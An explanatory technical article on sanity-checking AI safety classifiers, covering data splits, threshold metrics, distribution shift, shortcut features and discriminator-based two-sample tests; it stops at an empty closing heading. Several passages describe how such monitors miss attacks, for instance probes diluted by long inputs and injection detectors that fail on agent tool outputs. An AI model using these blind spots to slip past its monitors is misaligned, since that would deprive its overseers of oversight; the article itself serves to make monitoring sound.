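# Sanity checks for AI safety classifiers: detecting distribution shift and spurious signal

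## What safety classifiers measure and how a high score misleads

A safety classifier is a model trained to label an AI system's prompts or outputs, for example as harmful or benign. Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use safety classifiers to monitor them. Some classifiers screen for requests for help with hacking or weapons. Others screen for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, or prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email, a web page or other text the model will process. Researchers also use safety classifiers offline to count how often a model under test gives harmful answers.

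Developers usually report the quality of a safety classifier as a score on held-out examples, which they kept out of training. These scores are often close to perfect but often drop sharply on data from other sources. Sometimes the held-out examples resemble the training set more than real traffic does. In other cases, something irrelevant, such as the dataset a text came from, reveals the label. Sanity checks are small experiments that test for these faults before anyone relies on the score.

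### Kinds of safety classifier

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, lists three possible inputs to a classifier: the user's prompt, the model's response, and internal features of the model as it runs. A classifier that receives only the prompt can judge what the user asked for, but not whether the model complied.

Many current classifiers are guard models, which developers make by fine-tuning a general-purpose LLM on labelled examples until it produces a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" under a written policy. *Opir* (2026) traces the design to Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on a taxonomy of six harm categories. The later WildGuard covers harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals in one tool. Much smaller text classifiers can do similar work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen prompt-injection detectors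 that range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

A prompted language-model judge needs no training for the classification task. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, appended each text to a fixed detection prompt, sent both to an LLM and parsed the reply. This method gives a decision but no adjustable score, although Liu obtained a score from two judges by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. Some models combine features of prompted judges and guard models. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* are fine-tuned for safety classification, but they also take the developer's own policy as text at the time of use and apply it to user messages, completions or full chats.

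A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the internal activations of a frozen language model. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Kramár and colleagues define the standard linear probe as an average. If *x*ⱼ is the activation vector for token *j* in a text of *n* tokens, and *w* is a vector of learned weights, the score is

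*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

and the probe flags the text when σ(*s* + *b*) exceeds a threshold, where *b* is a learned constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used the activation at the last token of the user's message instead of an average. Either way the monitored model has already done the expensive computation, so a probe adds little cost. It can also run throughout a conversation. The probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built has about 350,000 trainable parameters and scores every token, in the user's requests and in the model's replies alike.

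Probes began as a research tool. In the 2010s, researchers used them to test whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and warn that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions. This also applies to safety probes, where a high score shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label but doesn't show what it is.

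### Splitting the data

Developers usually divide the labelled data into three parts. They fit the classifier on the training set, make the remaining choices (which version to keep, where to put the threshold) on the validation set, and compute the reported score on the test set. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), for example, divides 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. In the five-fold version, which Fomin used, the developer splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once.

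Safety datasets contain many near-copies, so splitting them at random into training and test sets can inflate a classifier's score. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) sent adversarial questions to 16 models under several attack techniques and settings. They obtained 563,216 prompt-response pairs from 9,968 source prompts, more than fifty per prompt on average. If they had split these pairs at random, most questions would have appeared in both sets, and a classifier could have scored well by remembering which questions tend to draw harmful answers. They used a grouped split, which keeps all pairs with the same question text in the same set. Shire and Kim did the same with families of paraphrases, and Alfano and colleagues with related conversations.

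Grouping keeps copies of a question from appearing in both the training and test sets, but texts from the same source can still appear in both. If an email archive supplies 10,000 benign texts, a grouped split still puts thousands of its emails in training and others in the test. Kramár and colleagues went further and used different kinds of prompts in each split. The ordinary benign prompts in their validation set had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set were all coding prompts.

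### Scores, error rates and thresholds

Most safety classifiers output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the text. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts flagged at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign texts flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so neither rate means much without the other.

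AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. But an operator has to run the classifier at a particular threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking quality from deployment decision quality, and a classifier can rank well and still fail at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose 1% of benign texts score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack. The AUC is 0.99, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 0.5% of benign texts must set the threshold above every attack and will catch none.

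Shire and Kim found a milder case in practice. They trained two neural detectors, one based on the language model DeBERTa and the other on DistilBERT. The DeBERTa detector had the higher AUC, 0.9983 against 0.9974. But when they measured only the part of the curve with false-positive rates below 10%, where a deployed filter has to operate, the DistilBERT detector scored higher, 0.937 against 0.850.

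For this reason Liu reported the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in the tool outputs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including the message "Password updated.", and blocking flagged outputs would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. A buyer could not have predicted the missed injections or the false alarms from the BIPIA figure alone.

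Developers should choose the threshold on the validation set and then keep it fixed, but they use different rules to choose it. Shire and Kim maximised F1, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. At that threshold, it flagged 5.44% of benign conversations in the test set and 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source. The nearly tenfold difference came from the data alone, since the probe and threshold were the same. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the benign text used to measure it as well as on the classifier.

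### Three ways the data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training or calibration data and its test or deployment data. The difference can be in the inputs, the share of harmful items or the labelling rule.

In an input shift, the texts look different but the rule for labelling them stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts, and it missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests. When they placed such requests among the code of whole software repositories, the probe missed 99.13%. The averaging in the formula above is probably the reason, since a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one nine-thousandth of the terms.

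A shift in the share of harmful items leaves the texts of each class as they were and changes only how common each class is. Test sets often hold about as many attacks as benign texts, whereas attacks in live traffic are rare. With π for the share of attacks, and TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates,

precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of their DeBERTa detector falls from 0.893 to 0.070 as the ratio of benign texts to attacks goes from 90:10 to 999:1. A true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1.3% would produce those figures. Among 100,000 texts at the 999:1 ratio, a detector with those rates flags 98 of the 100 attacks and about 1,300 harmless texts. The AUC and both rates are the same at either ratio, so none of them reflects the drop in precision.

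When the labelling rule changes, the correct label for a text can change even if the text does not. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content-moderation dataset of 50,000 posts in which a policy change altered 10,000 labels. *CoPE* (2025) shows that even a small edit to a hate-speech policy, such as moving one group from "protected" to "not protected", reverses the correct label for some posts. An off-the-shelf classifier can fail to match the deployer's policy from the first day. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a deployer's policy treated simply agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation by the assistant, but two of the classifiers had never been trained to enforce that rule.

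Labelling rules can also differ within a single evaluation. Jeon and colleagues labelled their training data by majority vote among seven automated judges, which assessed the responses. The judges' agreement on the full dataset was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The final test used labels from two public benchmarks, which applied to the prompts instead, so a polite refusal of a harmful request was labelled "harmful".

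### Spurious signal

A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not the property that the classifier is meant to detect. A classifier that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Keywords are a familiar example. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that a guard model that relies too heavily on them will catch many unsafe prompts but also block harmless users who write about safety. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector reached an F1 of 0.988 on its test set but flagged 31% of the benign prompts that they chose from public collections for their security-related or instruction-like content. They hypothesize that the detector relies on words and formats that accompany injections in the training data.

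A shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the link between feature and label holds, so a test set from the same sources cannot expose it. For example, a corpus might take all 1,000 of its attacks from one collection of jailbreak prompts and all 1,000 of its benign texts from an archive of office emails. Every email has a header with a sender and a subject line, and no jailbreak has one. A classifier that labels every text with an email header benign and everything else an attack would have a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 0% and an AUC of 1.0 on this corpus, but it would be useless on other text. Cross-validation would give the same result in every fold. So would a grouped split, because the header appears on both sides however the developer groups the emails.

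| Text | Correct label | Label under the header rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from the collection | attack | attack |
| Email from the archive | benign | benign |
| Ordinary question typed into a chatbot | benign | attack |
| Email with a hidden injection | attack | benign |

Each dataset contains a single class, so a classifier can predict the label from any feature that identifies the dataset. The header is one such feature, but vocabulary, length, line breaks or the names of the company's staff would work as well. A real classifier may combine these with features that do indicate an attack, and a perfect score doesn't show how much it relies on each kind.

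Public benchmarks can also let a classifier score well by recognizing which dataset a text came from. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main evaluation, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, including one of 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. A simple classifier trained on the activations could identify a text's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy, so a probe could have used the same information as a shortcut. The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on datasets absent from training.

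A validator needs to answer several separate questions before relying on a score. To check whether two datasets are alike, the validator trains a discriminator, a classifier that ignores the safety label and predicts which dataset an example came from. To check whether the score depends on the labels, the validator compares it with a shuffled-label baseline, which repeats the same training on randomly permuted labels. To find which feature the score depends on, the validator needs both baselines built on surface features such as length and matched examples, which are texts that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise alike. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all source datasets but one and tests on the one left out, which shows whether the classifier still scores well on a new source. The validator can establish whether it still scores well in live use only after deployment,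 by monitoring the traffic and labelling samples of it.

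## Training a discriminator to compare two datasets

When two datasets come from the same distribution, a discriminator can only guess which one a text belongs to. If it beats guessing on texts that were not in its training data, the datasets differ. The comparison needs no safety labels, so a validator can also run it on unlabelled deployment traffic.

### The procedure

1. Choose two datasets. Compare the training set with the test set to measure how far the test departs from the training data, or the test set with a sample of deployment traffic to measure how well the test represents live use.
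2. Remove the safety labels and mark each text with its origin, 0 for the first dataset and 1 for the second.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, then draw the same number of texts from each dataset.
4. Divide the texts into a training part and a held-out part, using a grouped split to keep related texts together.
5. Fit a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the origin of the texts in the training part.
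6. Compute its accuracy or AUC on the held-out part.
7. Compare the result with chance, which is 0.5 for either measure, and with a reference run that applies the same steps to two halves of a single dataset.

A discriminator can recognize attacks by their text even after the safety labels are removed. If half of the test set is attacks and live traffic is almost all benign, it can separate many of the texts on that basis alone. To find out whether the benign texts in the two datasets are alike, a validator should compare only the benign part of the test set with the traffic.

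Balancing the datasets matters because a discriminator that always predicts the larger one would reach 90% accuracy on 9,000 texts from one source and 1,000 from the other. Discarding 8,000 texts from the larger dataset solves this but wastes data. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) instead splits the larger dataset into slices about the size of the smaller one, trains a discriminator on each slice, and combines the results into one test.

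Duplicates and related texts can inflate a discriminator's score, just as they inflate a safety classifier's. The reference run can expose this problem if the validator assigns each group of related texts entirely to one half or the other. The two halves then have the same distribution but share no groups, so a score well above 0.5 means that related texts appear in both the discriminator's training and held-out parts.

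*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a reference run of this kind. The researchers had trained chat models to refuse harmful requests and wanted to confirm that their three test benchmarks differed from the training prompts. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a vector that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then fitted a logistic regression to balanced samples with five-fold cross-validation. The AUC was 0.998 for training prompts against AdvBench, 0.978 against SorryBench and 0.964 against HEx-PHI. For two halves of the training data, it was 0.503, or 0.512 with a second embedding model, so the high scores came from the data and not from a fault in the procedure.

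### Origins of the method

A two-sample test is any procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out the properties of the version that uses a classifier's held-out accuracy, and they credit the idea to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the classifier in Friedman's version gives every example a score, and a one-dimensional test then compares the two sets of scores.

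In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a small neural network on articles from the machine-learning conference NIPS to separate pairs of topics, such as Bayesian inference and deep learning. With between 138 and 394 held-out articles per pair, the test detected the difference in essentially all of 500 trials for each of five pairs. When both samples were articles on Bayesian inference, it reported a difference in 0.2% of trials, below the 1% limit they had set.

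Data scientists call this procedure adversarial validation. Zając (2016), in *Adversarial Validation, Explained*, proposed it for competitions in which the test set differs from the training set. In FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one*, three discriminators on customer data from the bank Santander had AUCs between 0.498 and 0.501, so they could not tell the training and test sets apart. In FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two*, a discriminator on financial data had an AUC of 0.87. Ordinary validation on these data had favoured a model that did worse on the competition's leaderboard. Validating instead on the 5,000 training examples that the discriminator rated most similar to the test set ranked two models in the same order as the leaderboard.

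Husain (2024), in *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, applied the method to LLM data. He suggests using it to compare training data with production data, one time period with another, or the data behind two fine-tuning runs, and gives an AUC of 0.60 as an example of a score high enough to indicate a difference. His tool for chat data uses tokens as features. In one case, the tokens that best separated the two files included markers from a prompt template, which helped trace a model's unexpected behaviour to an accidental change in that template.

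### From accuracy to a measure of difference

The accuracy of a discriminator has a direct connection to total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Write *P*(*A*) for the probability that a text from the first dataset's distribution falls in a set of texts *A*, and *Q*(*A*) for the same probability under the second. Total variation is the largest difference between the two over all possible sets:

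TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|, with the maximum over all *A*.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.)

Now let *A* be the set of texts that a discriminator assigns to the first dataset. With equally many texts from each dataset, the discriminator is right on a share *P*(*A*) of the first half and a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the second. Its accuracy is

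*a* = ½ *P*(*A*) + ½ (1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)).

The best possible discriminator chooses the set with the largest difference, which is the total variation by definition. If *a*\* is its accuracy, then

TV(*P*, *Q*) = 2(*a*\* − ½).

Any other discriminator uses a set whose difference is no larger, so 2(*a* − ½) is a lower bound on the total variation. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves both results, and *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) derives the same expression for the accuracy of detectors that separate human from AI writing.

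Suppose that 30% of deployment texts contain computer code but only 10% of test texts do. A discriminator that labels a text "deployment" whenever it contains code is right on 30% of the deployment texts and 90% of the test texts, for an average accuracy of 0.60. The lower bound on total variation is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.20, which equals the difference between 30% and 10%. The true total variation could be much larger, since the texts may also differ in ways that this discriminator doesn't measure.

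Lu and colleagues used the bound to compare recordings of self-driving cars on the road. A discriminator separated recordings from different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy, and recordings from different regions in one week with 66.5% accuracy. The corresponding bounds are about 0.07 and 0.33, so the discriminator detected a much larger difference between regions than between weeks.

### Comparing the accuracy with chance

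A discriminator will sometimes beat 50% on a finite sample by luck. The p-value is the probability of an accuracy at least as high as the observed one if the two distributions are identical. In that case, the discriminator has a 50% chance of classifying each held-out text correctly, and the number of correct answers among *n* texts follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. For large *n*, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√*n*).

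Suppose a discriminator identifies the origin of 220 of 400 held-out texts. Its accuracy is 0.55 and the standard deviation under chance is 1/(2 × 20) = 0.025, so

*z* = (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 2.0,

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The estimated lower bound on the total variation is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. But the accuracy of 0.55 is itself uncertain. Lu and colleagues replace it with the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, a standard interval for proportions. For 220 of 400, the one-sided 95% limit is about 0.509, and the bound on the total variation falls from 0.10 to about 0.02. The validator can be fairly confident that the datasets differ but not that they differ by much.

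The binomial calculation assumes that the held-out texts are independent. Four hundred messages from 40 conversations contain less information than 400 unrelated messages, so the formula would give a p-value that is too small. The validator can keep one message per conversation or use a permutation test that shuffles the dataset labels by conversation.

A permutation test uses the data to estimate how the score would be distributed by chance. The validator shuffles the origin labels of the held-out texts many times, moving whole groups together where necessary, and recomputes the score each time. If *k* of *B* shuffles produce a score at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1). *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) uses permutation for the standard accuracy test, and the same method works for AUC.

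With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.001, however different the datasets are. Lu and colleagues reached a limit of this kind on synthetic data, where discriminators with accuracies of 0.531 and 0.649 both had a p-value of 0.012. A validator should therefore report the accuracy or AUC next to the p-value, because only the score shows how large the difference is.

Both methods require scoring the discriminator on texts it was not trained on. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) compares two ways to do this. A single split is simple but leaves fewer texts for the test. Cross-fitting rotates the held-out part, as cross-validation does, so every text is used in the test. However, its p-values are valid only if the training procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing a few training examples barely changes the discriminator. The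 discriminators for different folds also share training data, so the simple binomial formula is no longer exact. Computing a permutation p-value for a cross-validated score requires repeating the whole cross-validation for every shuffle.

### How many texts the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derived an approximate formula for a discriminator with a true accuracy of ½ + ε on *n* held-out texts:

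power ≈ Φ( (ε√*n* − *z*₁₋α/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and *z*₁₋α is the matching normal quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05. For a power of 80% the expression inside Φ must equal 0.842. With a true accuracy of 0.52, so that ε = 0.02, the condition is

0.02√*n* = 0.822 + 0.842 × 0.4996 ≈ 1.243.

Hence √*n* is about 62, and the validator needs about 3,900 held-out texts, half from each dataset. The 400 texts in the earlier example would detect the same difference only about 20% of the time. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of ε:

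| True accuracy | Lower bound on total variation | Held-out texts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | about 150 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | about 620 |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | about 3,900 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | about 15,500 |

These figures exclude the texts needed to train the discriminator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out a trade-off between training and testing. A flexible model can find subtler differences and so raise ε, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer texts for the test.

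Statisticians disagree about how much power a validator loses by using a classifier to compare datasets. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied two normal distributions that differ only in their means. They found that a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy detects the difference at the best possible rate as the data grow, apart from a constant factor. That factor can still matter when data are scarce. Rosenblatt (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that accuracy-based tests detected differences less often than tests designed specifically for comparing two samples. The paper lists the coarseness of accuracy as one possible cause.

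Part of the loss can be avoided by using the discriminator's continuous scores instead of its accuracy. A held-out text classified with 51% confidence counts the same toward accuracy as one classified with 99% confidence. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that ignoring this confidence greatly increases the variance of the result, and describes a test that compares the discriminator's average score on the two samples instead. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) also recommends continuous scores, because the power of its test depends on how well the discriminator ranks the texts. A validator can therefore use AUC to test for a difference and keep accuracy for the bound on total variation.

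### Choosing a representation

A discriminator usually works on a numerical representation of each text. Computing a representation can discard differences between two datasets but can't create any, so a lower bound on the total variation between the representations also holds for the texts. A lower bound for the texts may not hold for the representations, and every choice of representation hides some differences from the discriminator.

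| Representation | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word or token counts | vocabulary, templates, formatting marks | word order, shared meaning behind different words |
| Sentence embeddings | topic and type of request | small changes in format, text beyond the length limit |
| The safety classifier's activations | differences in the information available to the classifier | properties that the chosen layer or token position does not encode |
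| The safety classifier's scores | changes in how often and how strongly the classifier flags texts | any change that leaves the spread of scores the same |

Length limits matter especially for prompt injections. One of the two embedding models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* processes at most 256 tokens, so an instruction hidden near the end of a long document would be cut off. Scores have a more serious limitation, because if a new type of attack receives the same scores as ordinary emails, the classifier misses every such attack and the distribution of scores doesn't change.

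A representation can also preserve too much detail. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to rank image generators by how hard their pictures were to distinguish from photographs. On raw pixels, the discriminators were almost perfect for good and bad generators alike, because all the generated images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. They were able to rank the generators after switching to features from a network trained on natural photographs. In text, invisible characters or line endings could make two datasets just as easy to tell apart. The safest starting point is to give the discriminator exactly the input that the safety classifier receives, after the same cleaning and truncation, so that it finds only differences that could affect the classifier.

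With enough data, a validator can train a discriminator on the text itself. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a small GPT-2-style network meant to detect differences in grammar, content and style. The researchers trained it from scratch so that earlier training data couldn't influence the result, and gave it only two layers to limit overfitting.

When there are too few texts to train a discriminator, a prompted LLM can act as one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares simulated tests of AI agents with real sessions. A judge model receives one transcript of each kind and picks the more realistic one, across 90 simulated transcripts. The pool of 30 real sessions includes 10 with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify a simulation. Each simulation continues a real session, and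 the main measure is whether the judge picks the continuation less often than the original. The original serves as a reference because the judge also rates some real sessions as unrealistic.

### Kernel and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests

A validator can also compare two datasets without training a discriminator. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as the safety classifier's score. For every value *z*, it computes the share of each sample at or below *z*. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of test texts but only 65% of deployment texts score 0.1 or lower, the statistic is at least 0.15.

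An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, so the validator has to run one test for each. To keep the overall false alarm rate at α, the validator applies the Bonferroni correction and reports a shift only if the smallest of the *K* p-values is below α/*K*. With 768 dimensions and α = 0.05, that threshold is about 0.000065. Separate tests also miss a change in how dimensions vary together if each dimension's own distribution stays the same.

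The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all dimensions together. It relies on a kernel, a function κ(*x*, *y*) that measures the similarity of two examples, and compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity across them:

MMD² = mean κ(*x*, *x*′) + mean κ(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · mean κ(*x*, *y*),

where *x* and *x*′ are different examples from the first dataset and *y* and *y*′ are different examples from the second. If the distributions are the same, examples from different datasets are on average as similar as examples from one dataset, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test supplies the p-value.

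MMD needs no training split, but its result depends on the kernel, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of examples. *Learning Deep Kernels* shows that testing a discriminator's accuracy is almost a special case of MMD in which the kernel is learned from data. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiment on conference articles, the discriminator test did slightly better than standard MMD. For example, when comparing articles on Bayesian inference with articles on deep learning, it had a statistical power of 1.00, compared with 0.906 for MMD.

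### The "Failing Loudly" experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of these methods on neural networks. They used two datasets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). To simulate shifts, they added noise, rotated or enlarged images, made adversarial changes, or removed images of one class. They varied the strength of the shift, applied it to 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 test images. The table shows the share of shifts that four of the methods detected at a significance level of 0.05.

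| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the label classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Discriminator with a binomial test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall used the outputs of the classifier being monitored. The discriminator did badly with 100 images or fewer, as expected for a method that uses half its data for training, but narrowed the gap with more images. For a validator with a few dozen deployment texts, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores is therefore a sensible first check. It may do less well than in these experiments, though, because the image classifiers produced ten class probabilities per image, while many safety classifiers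 produce a single score.

The discriminator was more useful for describing a shift. MNIST's own training and test sets differ, even though they are supposed to be a random split. Many of the images that the discriminator separated most confidently were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes confirmed the difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). Rabanser and colleagues also used the discriminator to estimate whether a shift was harmful. They labelled only the images that it assigned most confidently to the new data, then measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. By this measure, the MNIST shift was harmless.

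The researchers left language data to future work, and later tests on larger image models only partly confirm their ranking. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) measured how well each method separated shifted batches from unshifted ones, using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With the network ResNet50 and batches of 1,000 images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had an AUC of 1.00 on class probabilities and 0.86 on embeddings, and MMD had 0.83 on embeddings. The order reversed with batches of 10 images, where MMD had 0.75 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had 0.72 on embeddings and 0.61 on class probabilities. MMD was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it needs so much computation that Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave it only 1,000 reference images, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had 49,000.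 The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also becomes slow on large datasets, and a single check against a million reference examples took 95 seconds.

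## What the discriminator's result shows

When a discriminator's held-out AUC is well above 0.5 and the reference run stays near 0.5, the two datasets differ. The difference may not matter to the safety classifier, because the discriminator can use features of the text that the classifier ignores. An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it can result from equivalent datasets, a weak discriminator, a small sample, or datasets that differ only in their labels.

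### A high AUC doesn't measure the damage

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* shows how little we can infer about performance from the AUC. The discriminator separated all three benchmarks from the training prompts almost perfectly. The models were chat models, not classifiers, but the paper compares two ways of training them under the same shift. Both methods used the same pairs of safe and unsafe answers, but the standard method presented them in random order, while the staged method moved from easy pairs to harder ones. The table shows how often benchmark prompts drew a harmful answer, averaged over three models.

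| Benchmark | AUC against training prompts | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 21.2% | 5.9% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 27.3% | 15.2% |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 22.1% | 8.7% |

Staged training reduced the overall average rate of harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9%, although the AUCs were the same for both methods. AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to tell apart from the training data, yet it drew the fewest harmful answers on average. The three AUCs are so close to 1 that their order may mean little.

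The researchers learned more by sorting the prompts into types of harm. Rare types, those that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the benchmark prompts. After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the rare-type benchmark prompts and 16.5% of the others. The shift therefore probably led to some of the harmful answers, and the category counts suggest that these were in the rare types.

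The same shift can also affect safety classifiers very differently. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal computations. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of benign instructions, then ran the detectors on benign messages from real chatbot users. On Mistral-7B, GradSafe flagged 30.4% of the user messages and HiddenDetect flagged 2.6%. A discriminator trained to separate the two sets of texts would have had the same AUC whichever detector was used. However, HiddenDetect caught only 3.7% of attacks on average at that threshold, compared with 75.4% for GradSafe.

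Some large shifts do no measurable harm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) used a discriminator's AUC as one of four measures of shift for a model that detects tumours in tissue images. Images from two new sites differed strongly from the original ones, but the model performed substantially worse at only one site. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

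### Comparing the datasets within each class

A difference in the share of attacks is enough to make the check fail. Suppose 50% of training texts and 1% of deployment texts are attacks, but the attacks are alike in both datasets, and so are the benign texts. A discriminator that assigns every attack to the training set and every benign text to deployment is right on 50% of the training texts and 99% of the deployment texts, which gives a balanced accuracy of 74.5% and an AUC of 0.745. The safety classifier still has the same true- and false-positive rates on both datasets, although its precision is much lower on the deployment texts.

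Public data can contain differences of this size. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) combines nine sources into a collection of 43,523 texts, 55% of them malicious. In a test set built from five of those sources, 97% of the texts are malicious. A discriminator that only recognized malicious texts could tell this test set from a random sample of the collection with 71% balanced accuracy.

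To remove the effect of class shares, a validator can train one discriminator on the benign texts of both datasets and another on the attacks. In the example with 50% and 1% attacks, both would have an AUC of about 0.5. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) describes a formal version of this test. The method shuffles the origin labels only among texts of the same class, so each shuffled dataset keeps its share of attacks and the p-value reflects only differences within the classes.

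They also measure the size of each difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It divides exactly into two parts:

KL(text and label) = KL(label) + average KL(text within each class),

where the average uses the class shares of the new data. In the example, the first part is 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.50) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.50) ≈ 0.64, and the second is zero. If a validator instead estimated a total of 1.5, more than half of the divergence would come from differences within the classes.

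A within-class comparison requires safety labels for both datasets. For the benign class, comparing the benign test texts with all of the traffic is usually enough, because attacks that make up 1% of the traffic can raise the best discriminator's accuracy from 50% to at most 50.5%.

Attacks are harder to compare. At this rate, a sample of 10,000 deployment texts contains about 100 attacks, and a validator who collected only the texts that the safety classifier flags would leave out the attacks it misses. Even if the validator found all 100 and matched them with 100 attacks from the test set, training the discriminator on half of these 200 texts would leave 100 held out, and the test needs about 150 to detect a true accuracy of 0.60 with 80% power.

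### What to do after a failure

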